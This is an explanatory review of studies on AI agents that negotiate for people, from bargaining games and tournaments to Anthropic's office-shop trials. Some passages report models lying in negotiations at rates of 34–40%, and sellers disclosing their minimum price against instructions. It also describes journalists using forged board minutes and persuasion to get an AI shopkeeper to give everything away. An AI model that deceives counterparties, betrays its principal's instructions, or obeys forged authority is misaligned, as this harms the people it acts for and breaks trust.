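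People offered an even split in 27 of 130 rounds with another person, but in only 9 of 130 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 accepted about 85% of the lower offers, so people who moved first earned about 5 points more with it than with a human partner. When GPT-5.4 moved first, it offered exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds.

After refusing an offer, GPT-5.4 proposed that the person take 58 or 59 points on average. That left it about 42, worth only 17 after the delay. In 40 of 41 cases, it would have earned more by accepting the original offer. People also lost points by refusing, but then asked for far more. GPT-5.4's generous counteroffers probably explain why so few of its rounds ended without a deal, but a principal would have done better if the agent had accepted, unless the refusals taught people to offer more. GPT-5.4 had no memory from one round to the next, so it could not have planned for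 that.

In the third group, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid according to the points of an AI that had bargained with somebody else. Refusing GPT-5.4's offer could therefore cost a stranger money, and people accepted almost every unequal offer. The change is more striking because participants' own points counted only half the time, so refusing cost them less on average. But each group had only 26 people, and the main test treated about five decisions by each person as if they came from different people.

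The participants were less angry, disappointed and confused when they bargained with GPT-5.4 than with a person. Those with human partners more often said they had retaliated against unfair offers, while those with GPT-5.4 were slightly more likely to say they had probed for the least it would accept. People also felt more respected when a person might receive the AI's points. These answers cover part of what negotiation researchers call subjective value, a negotiator's satisfaction with the result, the process, the relationship and their own conduct. In an earlier study that Fu and colleagues cite, people who only imagined negotiating over a job expected less subjective value and less trust with an AI than with a person.

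The evidence on refusals is mixed. In one experiment with repeated offers of the same kind, people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person.

### What the label alone costs

GPT-5.4 bargained differently from people, so the lower offers in Osaka might partly have been a response to its behaviour. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ruled this out in their own experiment by using only human players. They put 2,234 Americans in groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as a human or an AI, and nobody knew their own label. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, one of which counted for a bonus.

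In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human (£0.73 a round compared with £0.88). When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.3 points to the supposed human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Supposed AIs joined slightly fewer deals (83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%), but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The earnings gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

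The researchers told half of the groups that the AI was acting for a human. This hardly changed the gap, although the study could not quite rule out a small effect. In the Osaka study, people were likewise no more generous in their own offers when somebody might receive GPT-5.4's points, but they were much more willing to accept its proposals. If both findings hold in real negotiations, mentioning the café's owner may help an agent mainly when it makes the first offer.

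### Business students and retailers

Most people in these two experiments were not trained negotiators. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at an elite American business school bargained with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. They received course credit and feedback and could win money in a lottery, so their pay depended less directly on the deal than in Osaka.

In the first exercise, students tried to sell a property to GPT-5, negotiating only the price. They reached a deal in 92.1% of 89 sessions. In the second, a take-home assignment, students negotiated several terms of a job offer just after a lesson on finding trades that benefit both sides. They reached a deal in 92.7% of 55 sessions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matched or outperformed the trained students. In the property exercise, however, the students were always the sellers, so any advantage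 in being the buyer would have helped GPT-5.

Chen and Huang's *Haggling with a Bot* (2026) studied contracts between firms by having people play retailers who had to agree with a language-model supplier on a wholesale price and a quantity. According to Fu and colleagues, the outcomes mostly resembled those of earlier negotiations between people. But when retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the models got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the gains.

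A retailer can lose money on unsold stock even after buying at a good price. For example, one who buys 100 items at $6 each and sells only half of them at $10 each loses $100. A retailer who can talk to the supplier can explain this risk and ask for a lower price to cover it, which may be why the models gained an advantage only without conversation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) also note that the suppliers in Chen and Huang's experiment behaved stably only after they were told the minimum profit to accept.

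### Similar totals, different conduct

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes experiments by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models reached deals more often than people did. A higher agreement rate does not by itself show that the models negotiated better, because a negotiator can reach more deals by conceding more.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied bargaining with a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for a chip of each other colour. The players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another.

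Suppose blue chips are worth 20 cents each to Ana and 90 cents each to Ben, while green chips are worth 50 cents each to both. If Ana trades ten blue chips for ten of Ben's green ones, she gains $3 and he gains $4. If she accepts only five green chips, she gains 50 cents and he gains $6.50. Their combined gain is $7 either way, because Ben gets the same ten blue chips and green chips are worth the same to both.

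The researchers recruited 216 people, who each played two games and kept their gains from one, and then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models. They also tested a "Bayesian" program written for this game, which estimates what the other players value based on the trades they accept and refuse. Each group contained only one kind of player. The table covers the version with three colours.

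| Players | Share of possible gains achieved | Proposer's average gain in accepted trades | Proposer's average gain if refused trades had gone through | Chips offered per chip requested, in accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

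People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and others often refused when they tried to gain more. GPT-4o, which played only with copies of itself, offered nearly two chips for each one it requested, and the other copies usually accepted. It lost little by doing this because each copy also received generous offers from the rest. Against the Bayesian program, or a person who had noticed the pattern, it would probably have given away much more than it got back. The experiment did not test this, since no group mixed different kinds of players.

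GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from May 2024. Qian and colleagues also tested two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but not the strongest models of that year. The two smaller models offered to trade exactly one chip for one in about 90% of their proposals and produced smaller gains.

### Three ways to sell an espresso machine

The café's purchase shows why these differences matter. With delivery this week, any price between $900 and $1,300 gives the café and the dealer a combined gain of $400. Suppose the dealer can choose among three agents.

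| The dealer's agent | Prices it asks for | Refusals | Dealer's gain | Café's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes at once | $950 | 0 | $50 | $350 |
| Settles in the middle | $1,150, then $1,100 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| Presses hard | $1,290, $1,270, then $1,250 | 2 | $350 | $50 |

All three deals create the same value, but only the second divides it equally. Refusing an offer also risks losing the deal. If the café walks away after 10% of refusals, the expected total value falls to $360 with the second agent and $324 with the third.

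Now suppose the café may need another machine later, and buying it from a rival dealer would leave the café $100 better off. The café would return to either of the first two agents but not to the third, so the third agent's expected earnings come from a single sale and are 0.81 × $350, or about $284. The second agent's expected earnings from the first sale are $180. If a customer who has bought once needs another machine with probability q, the second sale adds 0.9 × q × $180, so the second agent earns more on average than the third if q is above about 64%. The agent that concedes at once has the happiest customer but never earns more than $100 from the two sales.

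### A house price that ignores bargaining power

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast between people and models in a simulated house sale. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and each side knew only its own limit. People in an earlier experiment typically settled at $230,000, midway between the two limits. Four small OpenAI models then played the same scenario against copies of themselves, 100 times each. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. The typical price was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. All of these prices produce the same total gain of $10,000, so the total does not show the difference between people and models.

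Shah and colleagues also report that models playing buyers opened at the lower edge of the zone, while people began near the middle. This claim is weaker than the one about final prices because it relies on an "anchor" taken from a curve that the researchers fitted to each side's offers. Among people, the anchor was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If those were typical opening bids, buyers would have started by offering more than sellers were asking. Some models playing sellers made the buyer's task easier by revealing their minimum price early, against their instructions.

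Bargaining power also had little effect on the prices the models agreed to. When the prompt included details of the house and nearby sales, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $232,500 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. Without those details, it settled at $225,000 in both cases.

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not bargain better, but four small models cannot establish that.

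### Knowing what a partner wants

Knowing what the other side needs should help a negotiator. For example, a dealer who knows that a café is in a hurry can offer early delivery in return for a higher price.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model from 2025, bargained over a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. The researchers gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations of each kind. They scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

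The two scores added up to 1.096 when neither side had a list and 1.148 when both did. But when only the seller had one, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than without it. The models' written reasoning showed that they had understood the lists, often from early in the negotiation. The researchers therefore looked at how each new offer differed from the agent's previous one, using two measures:

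c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ) × Δ

The first metric measures how far the agent moved toward its partner on the terms the agent mentioned when reasoning about the partner. Δ is the change in the offer on a term, and d is +1 or −1, depending on which way the agent thinks the partner wants that term to move. The second metric measures what the agent gained on its own K most important terms, where the sign of θ shows which way the agent wants each term to move.

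Suppose a seller's top priorities are the price and the down payment. It predicts that the buyer wants a lower price, so it cuts the price by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the concession, c, 0.2. If the seller asks for nothing in return, its average gain across the two priorities, g, is (−0.2 + 0)/2, or −0.1. If it also raises the down payment by 0.3, g is +0.05. The models often made the concession without gaining on their own priorities. Their final deals depended much more on the first price anyone named than on what the two sides valued.

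Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents fill in a template before each offer, stating what they would give and what they would ask for. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The models may have lacked the skill to plan over several turns. They may also have treated the partner's list of wishes as requests to satisfy, since developers train them to be helpful. The results do not clearly distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the buyer gained at the expense of the seller's principal, so the agent was accommodating but showed little cooperative competence.

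Real partners rarely hand over such a list, and models make further mistakes when they have to work out preferences themselves. In the 160 negotiations of *Mind or Message?* (2026), agents nearly always reached agreement but lost 20.5% of the value they could have created together. In 76.6% of the deals, they missed the best option on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing. A model's guess about its partner's preferences also changed when the researchers changed the model's own stake but kept the transcript the same. The models were better at predicting what a partner would say it believed than at inferring the private facts behind those beliefs.

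### Results with stronger models

Some stronger models achieve most of the possible joint gain in a negotiation. Zhu and colleagues had pairs of students and pairs of identical models negotiate a job offer, and measured how much of that gain each pair achieved. They also tested the models with extra software that tracked what the partner seemed to want and planned each round.

| Negotiators | Share of possible joint gain | With tracking and planning |
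|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students even without the extra software, which helped weaker models most. The software may have worked better than the template for single offers because it kept a record of the partner's preferences and a plan throughout the negotiation, but the models and tasks also differed. The comparison with students is based on 23 pairs of students and 20 negotiations per model, and communication may be easier between two copies of a model than between two strangers.

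A high total was again a poor indicator of a model's conduct. Across the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues estimated lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2, and single digits or low double digits for models from xAI, the maker of Grok.

Liang and Xu's July 2026 study had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts with each other 9,840 times. The buyer knew how much demand to expect and the seller did not. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but the weakest group accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6% and the strongest never did. If delay is ignored, the strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible gains and the weakest captured 91.0%. All the models were slow, taking about three rounds on average against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Under the study's assumptions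 about the cost of waiting, the delay would have destroyed 21–34% of the possible gains.

Strength did not determine who got the larger share. When copies of the same model bargained, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Within the experiment's design, the division depended most on how patient the prompts told each agent to be. Whoever deploys an agent can choose this freely, so a firm could tell its agent to act as if it had plenty of time. Liang and Xu tested this only between models, and a person might respond differently. In Osaka, people refused about one in seven of GPT-5.4's unequal offers when nobody else stood to lose, even though they lost most of their points by waiting.

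## The MIT competition between negotiating agents

Firms can choose an agent's manner as well as its patience. In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan of MIT and three colleagues ran an online competition to find out which manner works best. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. The results appeared in PNAS in June 2026. Warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones, according to MIT Sloan's announcement of the paper, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Curhan concluded that people who negotiate with an AI agent may still need to "act like a human".

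### How the tournament worked

Entrants first tried out their prompts in a practice negotiation over a used lamp. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table, which the entrants had not known about in advance. The entrants then saw how their agents had done, and 197 submitted prompts for the final round. The final round had three exercises, on the price of a used chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job. More than a third of the finalists reported considerable or extensive experience of negotiating.

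Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so any lasting difference between agents had to come from their prompts. The researchers also instructed the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely only on the entrant's advice.

Each agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, so no agent could do well by drawing easy opponents. The 197 agents held 197 × 196, or 38,612, negotiations per exercise. The three final exercises and the 64,262 negotiations over the table bring the total to 180,098. Drafts of the study sometimes gave about 120,000, which apparently covers only the final round.

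The researchers scored four things:

- **Value claimed** was what an agent got for itself. For the furniture, this was the difference between the agreed price and the agent's best alternative, such as a shop's price for the same item. For the contracts, it was a number of points that depended on the terms, up to 3,500. An agent that reached no agreement got $0 or 500 points.
- **Value created** was the two agents' combined points, which the researchers measured only for the contracts.
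- **Subjective value** was the partner's satisfaction, measured with a questionnaire that Curhan and others had developed for people.
- **Efficiency** was the number of messages, with fewer counting as better.

### Rating the prompts

To measure manner, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and trying to understand the other side, while dominance meant pressing one's own interests, for instance by opening with a demanding offer. An agent could score high on both. "Therapist 2.0", for example, had instructions to build rapport above all else and to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect).

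A program then searched the transcripts for signs of each trait. The prompts affected how the agents talked, but only slightly. For every 20 points of warmth in the prompt, an agent expressed thanks about 0.06 times more per message and asked roughly 0.08 more questions. For every 20 points of dominance, it expressed thanks about 0.06 fewer times per message, and the conversation lasted about 0.8 messages longer.

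The warmth and dominance ratings both mix manner with tactics. GPT-4.5's instructions counted advice on raising the partner's subjective value as warmth, even though subjective value was one of the results warmth was supposed to predict. They also counted a demanding opening offer as dominance, although a negotiator can make one politely.

### More deals on slightly worse terms

The table below shows how an agent's own result changed when either trait was 20 points higher. "Unclear" means the researchers could not distinguish the change from zero.

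| Exercise | Average result | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$2.40 | −$2.40 | unclear | unclear |
| Chair | $28 | +$1.20 | unclear | +$1.20 | +$1.60 |
| Job | 1,634 points | +45 | −13 | unclear | +11 |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +90 | −36 | unclear | unclear |

Warmer agents earned more in every exercise, but in three of the four their deals had worse terms. They made up for this by reaching more deals. Agents that were 20 points warmer reached agreement more often, by about 8 percentage points in the table exercise and roughly 3 to 5 points in the others.

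In the rental negotiations, the gain from reaching more contracts outweighed the loss from worse terms. Each side scored about 2,750 points on average with a contract and 500 without one, so five more contracts in every hundred negotiations added about 112 points per negotiation. The worse terms lowered the score by 36 points in the 64% of negotiations that ended in a contract, or about 23 points per negotiation overall, so the net gain was about 90 points.

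Dominance was associated with a larger share of the value in the chair and job deals, but it clearly raised an agent's overall result only in the chair exercise. The effects of the two traits also seemed to be additive, so the data give little support to the idea that combining them has a benefit beyond their separate effects.

These effects were small, with warmth and dominance together explaining 1% or less of the variation in what an agent earned from one negotiation to the next. Results were more striking at the extremes. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness, and so many partners walked away that it struggled to claim value at all.

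Long conversations often ended without a deal. Agents stop once they agree and keep exchanging offers while they are far apart, so this pattern doesn't show that talking longer causes negotiations to fail.

The researchers' measure of value creation also depended mostly on whether a pair reached a deal. Pairs that agreed on a job contract created about 4,300 points together, with a standard deviation of only 87, and pairs that failed got 1,000. Among pairs that reached a deal, warmth had no clear effect on the total. Nearly all of these pairs found about the same trades, so the exercise is a poor test of which agents were good at finding trades that benefit both sides.

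Some agents in the tournament probably accepted deals that were worse than walking away. In the table exercise, the two sides' gains from a deal always added up to the same amount, which must have been about $100 because the average gain was about $50. If every deal had beaten both sides' alternatives, each gain would have been between $0 and $100, and the standard deviation could not have been more than $50. It was $63, so unless there are errors in the data, some gains were negative.

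### What else the prompts contained

The researchers did not assign warmth at random. Entrants wrote whole prompts, so those who mentioned empathy may also have given better advice on when to walk away. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by writing out its goals, the importance of each issue and when it should leave. An agent prompted to prepare this way also earned the most points in the contract exercises and the second-highest partner satisfaction of any agent. If warm prompts tended to include such advice, preparation explains some of the success attributed to warmth. Some entrants also did well by manipulating the opposing model rather than bargaining with it.

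The researchers compared the prompts that 157 people submitted in the two rounds. After seeing their results, people made their agents less warm and more dominant on average. They may have been reacting to the competition's ranking, or they may have noticed that warm agents got worse prices and overlooked how many more deals those agents reached.

The results may also depend on the setting and the model. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. GPT-4o-mini played both sides, so the tournament measured how that model reacts to warmth. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books on behalf of employees, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

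### Asking a model whether it is satisfied

Researchers measure people's subjective value partly because it affects what they do next. Vaccaro and Curhan cite research in which people who felt better about one negotiation earned more in the next, although pride in a good result could also make them do worse. In the competition, each negotiation was independent of the others, so satisfaction with one could not affect the next.

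The agents' answers also contained little information beyond whether they had reached a deal. The last column of this table follows from the other three.

| Exercise | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average satisfaction | After a deal | Without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | 5.10 | 5.7 | about 3.4 |
| Chair | 68% | 4.96 | 5.7 | about 3.4 |
| Job | 69% | 4.62 | 5.6 | about 2.3 |
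| Rental | 63% | 4.40 | 5.6 | about 2.2 |

After a deal, satisfaction scores hardly varied, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.3. In the table exercise, agents' gains from a deal differed by tens of dollars, but those that got a bad price reported almost the same satisfaction as those that got a good one. A person who knew that a better price was available elsewhere would probably answer differently. Warm agents' partners were more satisfied mainly because more of them reached a deal.

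The researchers checked a model's answers against people's. They took transcripts from a separate study in which people negotiated with each other or with an AI and then filled in the questionnaire. A model read each transcript, took the person's role and answered the same questions without seeing the person's answers. Across 228 cases, the correlation between the model's answers and the people's was 0.58. The researchers concluded that the patterns in their tournament probably reflect psychological dynamics that would also appear between people.

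That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A correlation of 0.58 means the model's ratings account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings. Some of that third may come from easy distinctions, such as whether the negotiation succeeded. The check also covered only the questionnaire. The people in those transcripts had decided what to say, what to offer and whether to accept, whereas in the tournament a model made those decisions too. The main finding about warmth depends on when partners walk away, and the check did not test whether people walk away from a cold negotiator as often as GPT-4o-mini does.

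Studies of people have mixed results. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one in which communicating warmly led to worse economic results in negotiations over price, and another in which deliberate displays of positive emotion made people more likely to close a deal. Both results would fit the tournament's pattern of more deals on worse terms, but they come from experiments with different tasks. People also bargain differently when they know their partner is an AI, as they did with GPT-5.4.

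### Assigning personalities deliberately

In their September 2026 paper, Vaccaro and Curhan propose a method they call personality engineering, which would deal with some of these problems. Researchers would give each agent a target level of warmth and dominance, such as 50 out of 100 on both, rather than collect prompts and rate them afterwards. They would keep everything else the same and use personality tests, human ratings and transcripts to check that the agent behaves as intended. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no new experiments.

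Such a study would not have to be larger than the competition. Five levels of each of two traits would make 25 personalities. If each one negotiated with all 25 in both roles, there would be 625 pairings. At 200 negotiations per pairing, the total would be 125,000. Because the researchers would choose the traits, two agents could not differ because one entrant had given better advice on preparation.

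The method could also answer questions that the competition left open, such as whether warmth helps only up to a point, or only against a dominant partner. It could also test whether an agent does best by starting warm and becoming firmer towards the end, which human negotiators find hard to do on cue. Classic negotiation advice is to be soft on the people and hard on the problem, which corresponds to high warmth and high dominance. Vaccaro and Curhan point out that people rarely manage to combine the two, so researchers have seldom been able to test the advice.

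Random assignment would show the effect of an instruction, which is not quite the same as the effect of a trait. An agent told to be warm might make concessions sooner as well as use kinder words. Researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the concessions by fixing the series of offers in advance and varying only the wording. Vaccaro and Curhan also acknowledge that a rise in warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as one from 70 to 80, and that the same setting may produce different behaviour in different models.

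They also suggest a way to use simulated partners without treating them as people. Researchers would run a large number of simulations and a smaller number of negotiations with people, then use the second to correct the first. In its simplest form, the calculation is

estimate for people = average model rating in the large sample + average of (human rating − model rating) in the small sample

Suppose a model rates satisfaction at 5.6 on average across 10,000 transcripts. The model and people both rate another 200 transcripts, and the people's ratings are 0.4 lower on average. The corrected estimate is then 5.2. This correction works if both samples contain the same kind of negotiation, so 10,000 conversations between two agents would not be a safe substitute for conversations that involve people.

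How much this method reduces the need for human ratings depends on how well the model predicts people's answers. If the model's ratings have a correlation of r with people's, and there are very many model ratings, the best version of the method reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − r² times its value with human ratings alone. At the competition's correlation of 0.58, that is about two-thirds, so ratings from 200 people combined with the model's would give about as precise an estimate as ratings from 300 people alone. That reduction is useful, but the study would still need most of its human participants.

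### Firm bargaining in the Yale simulations

Another large tournament seems at first to contradict the MIT result. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 Yale highlighted an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations between five leading models. The description matches a Yale-led study from April, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). Each model bargained over prices with every other model, as both buyer and seller, without knowing the other side's limit. Agents sent binding offers separately from their messages, so a program could always separate offers from talk.

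The model that did best opened with demanding offers and conceded slowly. It got the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and reached the fewest deals.

A seller that doesn't know how much each buyer would pay can make more sales and a larger total gain by starting high and lowering its price later than by holding firm. Suppose the espresso machine dealer, who needs at least $900, meets one café that would pay up to $1,300 and another that would pay up to $1,000. If the dealer asks both for $950, it sells two machines and gains $100 in total. If it insists on $1,250, it sells one and gains $350. If it starts at $1,250 and later drops to $950, it may sell to the first café at the higher price and the second at the lower, for a total gain of $400. This only works if the first café doesn't wait for the price to fall.

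Warmth in the MIT tournament mostly meant tone and attention to the partner, while accommodation in the Yale tournament meant conceding on price. An agent can thank its partner, ask what it needs and still concede slowly. Both results are compatible with that combination, but neither study tested it directly. The Yale tournament also compared only five models, which differ in many ways besides how they concede, so its link between strategy and success is an association too.

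Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two smaller models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, to bargain better. Imitating examples of negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them reach fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against a stronger model reversed the drop in deals, but also some of the increase in share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which favoured closing deals and did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

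## Claude as shopkeeper and as agent for office workers

The agents in the MIT and Yale tournaments traded imaginary goods on behalf of imaginary clients. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran three trials in which its own employees bought, sold and swapped real goods. In the first, Claude ran a shop and dealt with customers directly. In the other two, each employee had a Claude agent, and the agents bargained with each other.

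### A shopkeeper that was easy to talk down

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an AI ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge and nicknamed it Claudius. Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

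Employees soon found that they could talk Claudius into lowering its prices. It handed out discount codes, let other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee had first requested a cube as a joke, and then others wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

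Suppose a cube costs the shop $80 and a customer would pay up to $100 for it. The bargaining zone runs from $80 to $100, and any sale creates $20 of value. If Claudius sells the cube for $60, the customer gains $40 and the shop loses $20. The customer then has good reason to come back, but only for more sales below cost.

Claudius also missed deals that would have suited both sides. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also kept trying to sell Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that the employee fridge next to the shop had it for free.

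An employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius said this was an excellent point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. It also blamed missing tools, such as a system for tracking customers, and Claudius's poor memory for what it had learned. These causes need different fixes, but a trial with one shop and one model couldn't separate their effects. The customers were also unusual, because they started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. They knew it was a machine, and in laboratory games that knowledge often makes people more willing to exploit a cooperative partner. Claudius refused requests for dangerous instructions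 and sensitive items, but it seldom refused when only the shop's money was at stake.

### A manager from the same family

The December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, for which the company changed several things at once. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what the shop had paid for each item, kept records of its customers, and could collect payment before placing an order. It also got a manager, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

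The shop did much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

Seymour Cash was less strict than these numbers suggest, though. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer but approved about eight times as many, so it turned down only around one in nine. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite having Seymour Cash as CEO. Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so its second opinion added little.

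Anthropic reported that procedures were among the most effective changes. Claudius had been answering requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new prompt made it look up both before replying, so prices rose and waits became longer. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts. But customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts, and nobody ran a second shop with the old prompts for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from Claudius rather than its customers.

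Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases in their newsroom, and these new customers had little trouble manipulating Claudius. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part and twice got Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and later by giving it forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

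The forged minutes are a different problem from the discounts, because an agent that bargains firmly over prices can still lose everything if it can't check who is entitled to give it orders. Something similar had happened at Anthropic, where an employee won a vote on the new CEO's name by claiming, without evidence, to speak for a whole department. Claudius then announced that a member of staff had been elected as the actual CEO.

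### One market, run four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold used belongings on behalf of 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees, who met afterwards to hand over the goods.

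The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service. Since nobody could intervene, one man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend leaving people out like this in practice.

The researchers had secretly run the market four times in parallel, with the same people, belongings and interviews. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, but participants learned this only after filling in a survey about all four.

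This design lets the researchers compare the same person's results under different models. That matters because people with more desirable belongings will sell more, whichever model acts for them. When the same person has Haiku in one run and Opus in another, and the order is random, a consistent difference has to come from the model. The researchers could also compare sales of the same object. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

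| What changed with Opus instead of Haiku | Estimated effect | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.1 more | Yes |
| Chance that an item sold | 7 percentage points higher | Not quite |
| Price received when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |

The average price was about $20, so each price effect is roughly an eighth of a typical price. Someone who sold three things and bought three would be about $15 worse off with Haiku than with Opus. The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals because they cover only sales that went through. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities, which would make its bargaining look stronger than it was.

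Part of the advantage came from asking for more at the start. Opus offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

The price differences are value claiming. The extra deals could have been value creation if Opus had found trades that would otherwise not have happened, but there is no sign in the deal counts that a market full of Opus agents trades more. The real run, which was all Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199 (782 across all four). In the mixed runs, Opus may instead have reached the good deals before Haiku did.

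### Deals that looked fair

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and 1 and 7 meant unfair to one side or the other. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction, also rated on a seven-point scale, was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

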